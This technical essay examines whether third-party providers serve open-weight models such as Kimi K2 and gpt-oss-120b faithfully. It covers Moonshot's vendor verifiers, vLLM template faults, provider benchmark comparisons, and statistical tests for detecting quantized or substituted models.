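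*K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a guide for the open-source evaluation toolkit EvalScope, describes the toolkit's version of the test. Each request contains a conversation so far and a list of tools the model may call. The conversations average about 4,300 characters. In one, a user chats about whether a picture that anyone can download is still scarce. The model could have called a web search tool or a tool that fetches pages, but the official API replied without using either. The verifier sends the same conversation to another provider's endpoint and records whether the reply contains a tool call.

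The main measure, called *trigger similarity*, is an F1 score for how well the provider agrees with the official API on when to call a tool. Suppose that, on 100 requests, the official API calls a tool 40 times and the provider 36 times, and that 30 of these calls are on the same requests. Precision is the share of the provider's calls that the official API also made, and recall is the share of the official API's calls that the provider also made:

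precision = 30 / 36 = 83%  and  recall = 30 / 40 = 75%.

F1 is their harmonic mean, which works out as twice the shared calls divided by all the calls on both sides:

F1 = (2 × 30) / (36 + 40) = 79%.

The second measure, *schema accuracy*, is the share of the provider's tool calls that fit the tool's schema, a description of the inputs the tool accepts. For example, a search tool may require a list of queries, so a call without one is invalid. If 27 of the provider's 36 calls are valid, its schema accuracy is 75%.

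F1 detects differences that a simple count of calls would miss. In the example, the provider's tool-call rate is only four percentage points below the official API's, but the two made different decisions on 16 of the 100 requests, a churn of 16%. Neither measure checks whether the provider called the same tool or gave it sensible inputs, so a provider could search for the wrong thing every time and still do well on both.

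EvalScope's rough threshold for accepting a provider is an F1 score of 0.73, which is lenient. If the provider and the official API each call tools on 1,286 of the 4,000 requests, a score of 0.73 means they differ on about 690 requests, or one in six.

Some disagreement is unavoidable, because a model that samples its tokens at random will not always make the same decision twice. Moonshot's standard endpoint and its faster "Turbo" endpoint made 1,286 and 1,301 valid calls on the 4,000 requests, so their rates differed by less than half a percentage point. This gives some idea of how much variation to expect in the totals, and a provider whose total is hundreds of calls lower therefore has a real fault. But the totals don't show whether Moonshot's two endpoints called tools on the same requests, so we can't use them to estimate how far below 100% an F1 score can fall by chance.

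### From 218 valid calls to about 1,000

In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a developer ran the September 2025 version of K2 in vLLM and tried to match the official API's results on this test, but the first attempt failed badly.

| | Official API | vLLM at first | vLLM after the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Calls with a valid format | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Schema accuracy | 100% | 88% | 76% |

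The developer found three faults. The first and most damaging concerned the marker that opens the model's turn. The function that applies K2's chat template has an option for adding this marker, but K2's files accepted it through a catch-all for extra options instead of naming it. As a security measure, vLLM passes on only the options that a template function names, so it silently dropped this one. The prompt stopped right after the user's message, and the model tended to continue the conversation in plain text instead of replying or calling a tool. To find the cause, the developer built the prompts outside vLLM and sent them to a lower-level interface that doesn't apply a template, and most of the failures disappeared.

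The second fault affected conversations that already contained tool calls. A message that consists only of a tool call can have an empty text field. vLLM converted the empty text into a list with one empty item. K2's template was written to handle text, so it printed the code for the list into the prompt.

The third problem was in vLLM's tool-call parser. K2 should label each call with an identifier such as "functions.search:2". If earlier messages contained identifiers in another style, perhaps because they came from a different system, the model sometimes copied that style and wrote "search:2". The parser relied on the full stop to locate the tool's name, so it discarded these otherwise valid calls.

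Moonshot corrected the first two faults by changing the template files on Hugging Face, and the developer proposed changes to vLLM that would make it more tolerant. The number of valid calls then rose more than fourfold without any change to the weights, to 1,007 according to the post's table or 971 according to its text. The two figures may come from different runs.

The failure is hard to blame on a careless installation, because the developer combined a standard release of a widely used engine with Moonshot's own files. The engine's maintainers and Moonshot each had a defensible reason for what they did. A provider that used the same setup in good faith would have sold a badly broken K2. People who downloaded the model before the corrections and never updated the template may still have the faulty one.

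Schema accuracy would have been a misleading measure of the repair, because it fell from 88% to 76% as the set-up improved. At first the model attempted few calls, and most of those were valid. The F1 score after the fixes was 84%. Its precision and recall imply that vLLM and the official API both called a tool on about 1,090 requests, vLLM alone on about 240 and the official API alone on about 190. vLLM's overall rate of tool calls was therefore little more than one percentage point above the official API's, but churn, the share of requests on which only one of them called a tool, was still about 11%. Some of this churn is ordinary variation between runs, but there is no F1 score for Moonshot's two endpoints to show how much.

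### What the official API adds to the weights

The remaining 318 invalid calls occurred because the model sometimes called tools that the current request did not offer, such as an image generator that had appeared earlier in the conversation. According to vLLM, K2 is prone to this mistake, but Moonshot's API prevents it with a component called the Enforcer. As the model writes a tool call, the Enforcer blocks every token that would lead to a tool the request does not offer. vLLM had no such feature at the time, and the two teams were working to add it.

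The official API also renames every old tool-call identifier to K2's own style before passing the conversation to the model, so the model has no identifiers in other styles to copy. Fireworks, a provider that competes with Moonshot, found that K2.5 occasionally ended its reply in the middle of its reasoning, before making the tool call. Fireworks' *The Benchmark Gap* describes a fix that forbids the end-of-reply token during reasoning, and mentions that the official API has a similar rule.

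The official API's record of 1,286 valid calls out of 1,286 reflects Moonshot's whole service rather than the weights alone, much as R1's low rate of unsafe answers reflects DeepSeek's website with its risk control system. A company that relied on the official result and ran the weights in plain vLLM would have seen a quarter of its tool calls fail, even after all the fixes. The verifier measures how closely a provider resembles Moonshot's service, so a provider that serves the weights perfectly can still fall short if it doesn't build equivalents of the service's extra parts.

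Plain vLLM is a misleading choice for an evaluator worried about misuse. Renaming identifiers and restricting the list of tools are ordinary programming tasks that a capable attacker could do as well as Moonshot, so an evaluation that left them out would understate what the weights can do as an agent.

### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

In April 2026, with the release of K2.6, Moonshot published a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier. Kimi gives as one reason a benchmark that showed a stark contrast between a third-party endpoint and the official one. The new verifier has six parts, which Moonshot chose to expose particular faults in the way a provider runs the model:

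- A preliminary check confirms that the endpoint enforces the required settings. Providers must pass it before they go on to the rest.
- OCRBench, which involves reading text in images, takes five minutes and shows whether image input works at all.
- MMMU Pro uses more varied images to test how the provider prepares them for the model.
- AIME 2025 requires very long answers. Faults in the key-value cache and damage from quantization can show up here when short tests miss them.
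- The tool-call test is the one from the earlier verifier, with the same two measures.
- SWE-Bench consists of programming tasks that the model completes as an agent. Moonshot has not released this part, because it depends on a separate sandbox for running code.

Moonshot publishes the official API's scores for three of these: 91.0 on OCRBench, 78.8 on MMMU Pro and 98.4 on AIME 2025, averaged over 32 attempts. The AIME score is so close to the maximum that a provider's version of the model could be somewhat worse at harder problems without losing many points on AIME. Moonshot's 15-hour run of the whole suite used about 240 GPU-hours, which is manageable for a provider but not for most of its customers.

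The required settings are a temperature of 1.0 and a "top-p" of 0.95, so the engine picks only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Moonshot's API enforces both in thinking mode. It also checks that the customer's software sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each new message. Fireworks uses Moonshot's settings as defaults but lets customers override them, because developers expect that freedom. A Fireworks customer can run K2.5 at temperature zero, and no result from the official API applies directly to that setting.

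Fireworks ran the public parts of the suite on K2.5 and reports that its results matched the official API's. But it saw continuing instability when the model combined reasoning with tool calls, and notes that the tool-call test for K2.5 runs only with thinking switched off. An endpoint can therefore pass every public check and still be unreliable in the mode that agents are most likely to use. Fireworks suspects that the model itself causes the instability. If so, the official API has the same problem, and comparing another endpoint with it would not reveal the problem.

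Some of the faults that Fireworks describes came from the software around the model. When customers' software sent an empty reasoning field, the template wrote the word "none" into the prompt, and the model could start to repeat it. On launch day, an overloaded gateway returned empty replies marked as successful, so customers' programs did not retry. An evaluator whose program did not retry either would have scored those replies as wrong answers.

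### Moonshot as judge and competitor

Moonshot sells access to the same models as the providers it tests, so it gains when customers conclude that other hosts are unreliable. In its announcement of the K2 Thinking results, Moonshot links to its official API and describes it as delivering "a major performance boost" on tool calls, citing a test by Andon Labs. The verifier's design also favors Moonshot, because it scores providers by how closely they match the official API, so none can outscore it. A provider that made better decisions than the official API about when to call a tool would get a lower F1 score.

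Still, not all of the results have to be taken on trust from Moonshot. Anyone can rerun the public half of the tool-call requests, and both a vLLM contributor and a direct competitor have rerun Moonshot's tests. The vLLM investigation went somewhat against Moonshot's interest, since two of the three faults lay partly in Moonshot's own template files, which Moonshot then corrected. Moonshot also gives providers early access to new models so that they can test their systems before customers arrive. Outsiders can't check the private half of the tool-call requests or the SWE-Bench test, but keeping some requests private prevents providers from tuning their endpoints to them.

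OpenRouter, which doesn't sell its own models, passes customers' requests to many providers and checks every tool call that comes back. In *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025), it reports that K2 providers differed in how often they called tools in real traffic, which supports what Moonshot found in its test. Customers use different providers for different work, which could by itself explain the difference. OpenRouter tried to allow for this by comparing the same applications across providers and giving large customers less weight. It showed only a sample of the data, to give providers time to respond. OpenRouter has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with them, and Clark says that none has ever deliberately lowered a model's quality, which traffic data can't prove.

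### A year of gpt-oss-120b

K2 might be unusually hard to serve, so OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a useful comparison. Many providers offer it, and several groups have tested their versions. Days after its release in August 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran the AIME 2025 problems 32 times on each endpoint, with the model's reasoning effort set to high. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that six providers each had a median score of 93.3%, or 28 of the 30 problems. The others scored lower, with Microsoft Azure at 80.0% and CompactifAI the lowest at 36.7%.

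CompactifAI's result is the least surprising, because it sells heavily compressed models. But its press release had said that they "retain original accuracy", and on this test the compressed model solved 11 problems, compared with 28 for the original. Azure had the right weights, but an engineer there explained that an old version of vLLM had ignored the reasoning-effort setting. Every request therefore ran at medium effort, even when the customer had asked for more.

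Azure fixed this within days. Artificial Analysis has since built a broader test, the Endpoint Accuracy Index, which gives each endpoint's accuracy as a percentage of the official weights' score on the firm's own servers. The table compares the two charts from August 2025 with the figures for autumn 2026 in Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*.

| Provider | AIME 2025, first chart | AIME 2025, 20 August 2025 | Accuracy index, autumn 2026 |
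|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83.3 | 80.0 | 104 |
| Nebius | 93.3 | 93.3 | 102 |
| DeepInfra | 93.3 | 93.3 | 98 |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0 | 93.3 | 97 |
| Parasail | 90.0 | 90.0 | 97 |
| Novita | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93 |
| Cerebras | 93.3 | 93.3 | 92 |
| Groq | 86.7 | 93.3 | 90 |
| Together AI | 93.3 | 93.3 | 81 |
| Google Vertex | – | 83.3 | 78 |

The first two columns support the view that providers' faults are mostly temporary, since Azure and Groq both caught up. Clark adds that the spread had narrowed considerably by September. But in the last column, from more than a year after release, two of the 15 providers now listed are about a fifth below the reference, though nine are within three percent of it. Together AI was among the leaders on mathematics in 2025 and is near the bottom now, while Amazon has gone from the bottom to the top. The tests differ, so these shifts in rank don't prove that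 either endpoint changed, but they do show that a provider's good result on one test is weak evidence of how it will do on another a year later.

The index averages three ratios, with equal weight for tool calling, hard academic questions and questions about long documents. If *e* is an endpoint's score on a test and *r* the reference's, then

index = 100 × (*e*₁/*r*₁ + *e*₂/*r*₂ + *e*₃/*r*₃) / 3.

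The index can hide a serious fault. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that some gpt-oss-120b endpoints scored 22% on tool calling, against 37% for the reference. If such an endpoint matched the reference on the other two tests, its index would be about 86, which looks like a moderate loss across all three. But its tool-calling score would be two-fifths lower than the reference, which would affect somebody building an agent but not somebody asking academic questions.

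An endpoint counts as matching the reference if the 95% confidence interval for its result includes 100%. According to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*, the interval reflects variation between repeated runs of the same questions, and the long-document test has only 25 questions. A noisy endpoint has a wider interval, so it is more likely to count as matching.

An endpoint can be accurate but unreliable. DeepInfra's endpoint was 98% as accurate as the reference, but about 32% of requests to it failed with an error, a rate limit or a timeout. Whether these failures affect a published score depends on how persistently the evaluator retries.

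None of these comparisons counts refusals, but the faults they found could affect them. A reasoning model's chain of thought can determine whether it refuses, so an endpoint that cuts the reasoning short without notice may change refusal rates as well as mathematics scores. The accuracy figures would not show whether refusals became more or less frequent.

### Token Arena's nineteen endpoints

Gao and colleagues' Token Arena covers 19 endpoints for gpt-oss-120b. In its results table, scores on AIME 2025 range from 41.5% to 51.0%, a gap of 9.5 points, although the abstract and other passages give 12.5. On HumanEval+, a programming test, the gap was 5.7 points. Speed varied twelvefold and price about threefold.

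Gao and colleagues attribute the accuracy gap to precision. The six endpoints labeled "FP8" or "Turbo" averaged nine points lower on AIME than the 13 they describe as 16-bit. This explanation calls for caution because the original gpt-oss weights are mostly 4-bit, so the 16-bit endpoints have no extra precision to preserve. Providers' "Turbo" endpoints may also have different output limits or reasoning settings. And if the group averages differ by nine points while the whole range is 9.5, the endpoints within each group must have scored almost identically. Scores on a 30-problem test rarely cluster that closely unless each endpoint runs it many times.

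Token Arena's low scores are a bigger puzzle. Artificial Analysis had most providers at 93.3% with the same model on the same competition, roughly twice Token Arena's figures. A lower reasoning effort or a shorter reply limit in Token Arena's tests could explain this. The two evaluators' scores differed by more than 40 points, several times the 9.5-point gap between providers within Token Arena. That gap is evidence that endpoints differed under one set of conditions, but it cannot be used to correct OpenAI's published scores.

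### Quantization or parsers

OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026) reports no measurable effect of quantization alone on tool calls and says that the parser is usually at fault. Customers often suspect instead that a weak endpoint is secretly running a more heavily quantized model. In a comparison on GPQA-Diamond, one provider's 4-bit endpoint did better than other providers' 8-bit ones. K2's history also fits OpenRouter's account, since none of the three faults in vLLM involved weight precision.

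OpenRouter and Token Arena may both be right about what they measured. A tool call is short and rigidly formatted, so a formatting error breaks it but a slight rounding error usually doesn't. Rounding errors can do more harm in long mathematical solutions. Output limits are a third, separate cause of lower scores, and testing the model's weights would not reveal them. For GLM-5.2, the Z.ai model that CAISI tested, Artificial Analysis found that the most restrictive endpoints cut replies off before the model had finished reasoning and scored half the reference or less on hard academic questions.

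OpenRouter now rates providers about every five minutes on speed, valid tool calls and benchmark scores, and sends tool-calling requests to the better ones. In the first days of this system, the rate of invalid tool calls for two of Z.ai's models fell from around 8% to around 1%. If failures are independent, this cuts an agent's chance of at least one invalid call in ten from 57% to 10%. This before-and-after comparison has no control group, and OpenRouter is advertising its own product. But the size of the drop suggests that a small number of poor endpoints had caused most of the errors.

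A customer who names only the model may be routed to different providers at different times, so a test of any single endpoint covers only part of the service. To rely on an evaluation, the customer would have to fix the provider or test all the providers that the router might choose. The incentive to route is strong. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) estimated that choosing among providers would cut the cost of one Qwen model by 38% compared with buying from its developer. They warn that their data cover price, speed and compatibility and don't show that the cheaper providers give equally good answers.

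### Scores of open and closed models

Provider faults also affect people who never use these endpoints, because evaluators run their tests on them. Epoch AI calls the choice of provider the largest source of variation in evaluation results, especially for open models. To measure it, the group ran GPQA-Diamond four times per provider, counting a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after three retries. Some endpoints returned rate-limit errors or empty replies. Others had output limits too low for the test (32,000 tokens or less for gpt-oss-120b). When Epoch AI reached Amazon's endpoint through OpenRouter, the reasoning-effort setting was lost, so gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

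Epoch AI normally reruns a test until the errors are gone, so errors should affect its published scores less than this experiment implies. OpenRouter paid for the credits, but Epoch AI kept editorial control. OpenRouter interprets most of the variation between providers on GPQA-Diamond as noise when the models are mature. This is compatible with Epoch AI's account, because the clearest problems were with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, and providers served the older Qwen3 noticeably better.

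Oliva says that differences between providers are largest when a model launches, and K2 needed weeks of further repairs even though its developers had prepared code for vLLM and SGLang in advance. Evaluators want to publish in those same weeks, so a score from launch week can stay on a leaderboard long after the provider has fixed the fault that lowered it.

Testing through the developer's own API would avoid many of these faults, but Epoch AI notes that developers' services often give weaker guarantees of data security than other hosts do. This matters most to the owners of benchmarks with secret questions, who have the most to lose from a leak. As a result, the benchmarks that models are least likely to have seen in training tend to be run through less reliable endpoints.

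Hosting faults such as truncated replies, dropped settings and broken parsers lower a score far more often than they raise it. They mainly affect open models, since customers reach most closed models through the developer or a few close partners. Comparisons between the two groups therefore tend to exaggerate how far open models are behind. Suppose the best closed models gain two points a month on some benchmark, and a faulty endpoint lowers an open model's score by six points. The open model will look three months further behind than it is. Hosting faults don't explain the whole gap, though, since CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind on servers that it had set up and checked itself.

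Later provider tests make a hosting fault a less likely explanation for that result. Artificial Analysis also ran V4 Pro's official weights itself. Most providers' endpoints matched this reference run, and DeepSeek's own endpoint scored slightly higher. V4 Pro seems to lose little performance when a competent third party hosts it, at least on those three tests. Evaluators of other new open models can't assume the same without checking.

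Two published scores for the same model may not be comparable even if the provider serves it perfectly. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, Epoch AI found that changing the *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions, moved K2 Thinking's result by up to 15%. The developer MiniMax reports that results on a customer-service test differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one most evaluators use. If an open model scores far below its developer's figure, an evaluator has to rule out the provider, the scaffold and the interface as causes before concluding that the developer exaggerated.

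## Checking a copy or a provider without repeating the whole evaluation

Someone who wants to reuse a model's evaluation results for a variant only needs to check whether the variant behaves differently from the original, which takes far less work than repeating the evaluation. The method depends on what they can access. Someone who downloads a quantized build can often run the original too and compare their outputs on each prompt, while a provider's customer may see only the text the API returns.

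### Running both versions on the same prompts

In a *paired test*, the tester gives both versions the same prompts, with the same chat template, settings and judge, and looks at the prompts where the verdict changes. Suppose 50 verdicts change on 500 harmful requests, a churn of 10%. If 25 go from refusing to complying and 25 go the other way, the shift is zero. If 40 go from refusing to complying and 10 go the other way, the variant complies with 30 more requests, a shift of 6 percentage points.

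To see whether chance could explain the 6 points, score each prompt +1 if the variant newly complies, −1 if it newly refuses and 0 if the verdict stays the same. The shift is the average score. If changes are equally likely in both directions, the expected score is zero, so its variance is the expected value of its square. The square is 1 for a changed verdict and 0 otherwise, so the variance is simply the churn, *k*/*n* for *k* changes on *n* prompts. Averaging over *n* prompts divides the variance by *n* again, which gives a standard error of about

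√(*k* / *n*²) = √*k* / *n*.

Here the standard error is √50 / 500, or 1.4 points. The formula is the same as for numerical drift between engines, but uses a count instead of a share. The 6-point shift is more than four standard errors from zero. If each of the 50 changes were equally likely to go in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 40,000 tries.

Pairing helps because prompts on which the versions agree add no noise. If the tester had used a separate set of 500 prompts for each version, and both refused about 60% of the time, the standard error would have been 3.1 points. Matching the paired test's precision would take almost five times as many prompts. The saving on real benchmarks varies. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, reports an overall factor of 4.2 across 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals.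 *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a median factor of 2.15 for 40 pairs from a public leaderboard.

A tester also needs to know how many verdicts change when the model stays the same. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 questions. They then repeated the run with the same setup, with a different engine, with fewer GPUs and with another type of GPU. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of verdicts changed each time, with no significant loss of accuracy. A tester can measure this baseline for any set of prompts by running the original model twice.

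Their results also suggest that churn alone is not a sign of damage. An 8-bit copy of the model changed 8.7% of verdicts and lost no accuracy. The original weights with an 8-bit key-value cache and 8-bit attention changed 9.0% and lost 0.79 points of accuracy, a loss that chance would produce about twice in 100,000 tries. Churn was nearly the same in both, so only the direction of the changes, toward or away from correct answers, distinguished the harmless variant from the worse one.

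A paired test can't identify the cause of a shift. When Kübler and colleagues ran a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.3 70B in vLLM, it lost 39 points. The drop was much smaller in a spot check with the Transformers library, so they suspect a bug in vLLM. Testers should therefore run the variant in the same software as its users. They should also set the scoring rules in advance. Singh raised one model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only the rule that extracts the final answer from its output.

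Testers can shorten the comparison by dropping prompts that are unlikely to change. Kübler and colleagues ran the original Llama ten times at a temperature of 0.3 on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. Removing these almost halved the test but kept 86% to 89% of the verdicts that changed in two variants. The same method should work for refusals, since many of the verdicts that change are close calls, but it has two drawbacks:

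- The shift on the shortened test is larger than on the full one. If all 50 changes in the earlier example fell among 250 remaining prompts, the 40/10 split would give a shift of 12 points instead of 6.
- The prompts that the original always refuses may include the most dangerous ones. A badly damaged build might start to answer them, so a safety test should keep some.

Most testers care about several behaviours, such as refusals of harmful requests, needless refusals and refusals in other languages. Pooling the results into one total works if they all get slightly worse, but a gain in one can hide a loss in another. The largest drop among several tests, however, will look large by chance alone. Kübler and colleagues account for this by simulating each changed verdict as a coin flip, recording the largest standardised drop across all the tests, and repeating this many times to see how often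 chance produces a drop as large as the real one. Someone with dozens of builds to choose from could use a quick screen, such as Kadadekar's check of refusal wording, to decide which to test first.

### Equivalence within a margin

A finding of "no significant difference" does not establish equivalence, because the data may be compatible with a large shift as well as with none. If the verdict changes on 10 of 100 prompts, seven towards complying and three towards refusing, the net shift is 4 percentage points towards complying, with a standard error of 3.2. That is not significant, but the 90% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +9.

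An equivalence test instead assumes that the variant's score has shifted by a meaningful amount, and the data must rule that out. Beforehand, the tester chooses a margin *m*, the largest shift that would not matter. One test checks whether the data rule out a rise of *m* or more, and another does the same for a fall, each with a 5% chance of error. Both succeed exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −*m* and +*m*, which is the rule Kaya applied. In the 500-prompt example with a 25/25 split, the interval runs from −2.3 to +2.3 points, so the data establish equivalence within three points but not within two.

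A variant can be measurably worse than the original and still count as equivalent, if the loss is within the chosen margin. The 8-bit cache that lowered Llama's score by 0.79 points has a 90% interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.1, so the loss is real but well within a two-point margin. *NOLLI* (2026) found the same pattern with puzzles in English and Korean. Four models had a detectable gap between the languages, but no gap exceeded 4.8 points, and the margin was ten. A ten-point margin would be far too wide for most safety decisions, since Kadadekar counts a drop in refusals of that size as a hidden danger.

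The number of prompts required depends on the margin and the churn. If the true shift is zero, an 80% chance of establishing equivalence takes about

*n* = 8.6 × churn / *m*².

With 10% churn, that is about 340 prompts for a margin of five points, 2,100 for two points and 8,600 for one. Any true shift raises these numbers. Singh publishes tables that use a factor of 6.2 instead of 8.6 and says they give an 80% chance of success. Each of the two tests does have that chance on its own, but the chance that both succeed is only about 60%, so the counts in the tables should be roughly 40% higher. The smaller factor is enough for a safety team that only needs to rule out a fall in refusals.

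A test's difficulty is a poor guide to how many questions it needs. In Singh's data, typical churn was 14.0% on MMLU but 4.8% on the harder GPQA, so MMLU needs almost three times as many questions for the same margin. Even at that lower churn, a single paired run on GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions could not reliably establish a margin below about 4.6 points. An unpaired comparison, such as the one CAISI made with the developers' scores, is usually less precise.

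The margin should depend on the decision the test will inform. If the original refuses 97% of harmful requests and the pass mark is 90%, the margin can be just under seven points, which takes a few hundred prompts to test. If the original refuses 91%, the margin has to be under one point, which takes thousands of prompts.

Published claims rarely meet this standard. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, taken from research papers, model cards and vendors' documents. None had a margin stated in advance, and none was published with question-by-question results for the tests it relied on. Among 309 comparisons of newer models from Red Hat, 17% established equivalence within two points, 6% showed a detectable difference, and 78% did neither. Many of the claims may be true, but readers can't confirm them from the evidence given.

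### Why benchmarks rarely expose a quantized substitute

A tester who can run the original model locally can also use the paired test on a provider, because the test needs only the text of the replies. But the test covers only the behaviours on the tester's list, and the provider may be using a cheaper model or a quantized copy that differs from the original in other behaviours.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether benchmark scores can catch this, using 8-bit copies of five models, and found most scores too close to tell apart. Llama 3 70B scored 88.4% on GSM8K and its 8-bit copy 87.5%, but results for each varied by more than 1.5 points between runs. Qwen2 72B scored 86.8% and its copy 86.9%. Some smaller models lost more, such as Llama 3 8B, which fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on a mathematics test.

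A provider that wanted to hide the substitution could shrink the gap further. If it sent a fifth of its requests to a copy that scores one point lower, its average would fall by only 0.2 points. It could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send those to the genuine model. If the provider doesn't disclose its temperature setting, a lower score may be due to that setting rather than to a substitution.

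Cai and colleagues found that other simple checks worked no better. When asked, models usually named their family or developer, but they correctly stated their size or precision less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction could also make them give another name. Text classifiers that tell different models' writing apart with about 98% accuracy did no better than guessing when they had to distinguish originals from 8-bit copies. Comparing replies word for word at temperature zero is too strict. In 100 queries, replies from several providers never exactly matched those from a local copy, so this check would have flagged all of them.

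Some APIs also return the probability of each token, which gives a much stronger signal. But many providers don't offer this, and the probabilities vary slightly with the software and hardware.

### Comparing two sets of replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the provider's text with reference text statistically, without scoring any answers. Their test works as follows:

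1. Choose a set of prompts, for example 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles to continue.
2. Collect about ten replies to each prompt from the provider and ten from a trusted copy of the model, with the same sampling settings.
3. Measure how similar two replies to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same character.
4. Compare the similarity within each set with the similarity between the sets.
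5. Shuffle the replies between the two sets many times, repeat the calculation each time, and see how often shuffling alone gives a difference as large as the real one.

If *S* is the average similarity of two replies, the fourth step calculates

*D* = *S*(reference, reference) + *S*(provider, provider) − 2 × *S*(reference, provider).

Suppose two reference replies match at 8 positions on average, two provider replies also match at 8, but a reference reply and a provider reply match at 6. Then *D* = 8 + 8 − 2 × 6 = 4. If both sets of replies came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and *D* would be close to zero.

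In simulations with ten replies per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a quantized or watermarked model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin then applied it to 31 endpoints for four Llama models, run by nine companies in the summer of 2024. They flagged the 11 endpoints whose text differed from that of Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and at least one of its models was about as far from Meta's weights as a different company's model would have been. All the endpoints from Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed. According to the paper, the company did not see the results before publication.

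Each audit cost less than a dollar. Customers can also use the test to compare an API with itself at an earlier date and check whether a closed model has changed.

Cai and colleagues got weaker results from the same test. It detected an 8-bit copy of a smaller model less than 20% of the time. It did better on a larger model, but its detection rate fell to the false-alarm rate when only a fifth of the replies came from the 8-bit copy.

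### One reply per prompt

Asking for ten replies to the same odd prompt also makes an audit easy to recognise. The rank-based uniformity test of Zhu and colleagues uses ordinary user questions and sends each one to the provider only once.

The tester generates 100 replies to each question with a local copy of the model. For every reply, including the provider's, the local model ranks all possible tokens at each step from most to least likely. The reply's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so replies with less likely tokens score higher. If the provider's reply scores higher than 83 of the 100 local ones, its position is 0.83.

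If the provider runs the same model with the same settings, its reply is equally likely to rank anywhere among the local replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, about ten of the positions from 100 questions should fall between 0 and 0.1, ten between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. A different model tends to produce too many positions near one end or in the middle, and a standard test measures how far the positions depart from an even spread.

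To measure detection, Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests sent to an altered version from 0 to 100% and averaged the detection rate across those shares. On this scale, a test that flagged 5% of providers at random would score 0.05.

| Altered version | Rank-based test | Two-sample test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
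| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Hidden jailbreak instructions, two models | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

Neither test reliably detects 8-bit copies, but most 8-bit builds have shown no significant shift in refusals. The 4-bit results are more worrying for safety, because quantizing to 4 bits can shift refusals and a provider that used a 4-bit copy for a small share of its traffic would often escape detection. Hidden instructions that weaken a model's refusals are much easier to detect.

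### Allowing for honest differences

Both tests assume that an honest provider uses the same settings as the tester's reference. But providers choose their own temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts, often without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that tolerates such choices but still catches a provider that sends some of its requests to another model.

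The tester sends, for example, 200 ordinary prompts and collects one reply to each. A local copy of the claimed model reads each reply and calculates how surprising the text is, adding up −log(*p*) over the tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave each one. The reply's score compares this total with what the model would expect of its own text:

*z* = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

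The tester then finds the temperature at which the 200 scores add up to roughly zero. An unusual setting tends to make the replies all more surprising or all less surprising, so this step removes most of its effect. A reply from another model is likely to remain surprising at any temperature. Finally, the tester counts the replies with *z* above 3 and flags the provider if there are too many.

To decide how many is too many, Mei and colleagues ran the same procedure on text from the genuine model under 16 to 19 acceptable configurations. For each configuration, they found the count that genuine batches exceed at most 5% of the time, then used the highest of these counts as the limit. For 200 replies, the limit was between five and eight.

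They tested the method on 26 endpoints they classed as honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B-it. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. They then simulated providers that replaced 10% of replies with another model's, in 16 combinations of claimed model, reply length and substitute. With 200 requests, the chance of detection was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 combinations, and the median was 0.99. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

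In all three weaker results, the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the release before the claimed Qwen model. On short replies, the chance of detection was 0.33 or 0.42, depending on who hosted the substitute. On long replies from the developer's own platform, the chance was zero, and it was at most 0.07 even when a quarter of the replies were substitutes. An old release is a tempting substitute because customers are unlikely to notice it. Its refusals may also differ from those of the new release.

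When Mei and colleagues recalibrated adapted versions of the rank-based and two-sample tests to accept the same range of honest settings, neither detected 10% substitution at all in the main comparisons. The older tests are still useful to a tester who knows the provider's exact settings. That tester can accept a narrower range, and the tests can then detect changes that API-TAIL is designed to ignore.

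Quantization is one such change. API-TAIL treats 4-bit and 8-bit copies of the claimed model as honest, and it flagged endpoints with 4-bit weights in at most 1.3% of audits on short replies. A pass is therefore evidence that the provider isn't using a different model, but not that the model still refuses the same requests after 4-bit rounding.

The label "honest" also rests partly on trust, because Mei and colleagues assigned it based on providers' own descriptions and a short check that the providers obeyed the temperature setting. They set aside ten endpoints that used 4-bit weights, added system prompts or ignored the temperature setting. One of these, which openly adds its own system prompt, failed 79% of audits on short replies and 99% on long ones.

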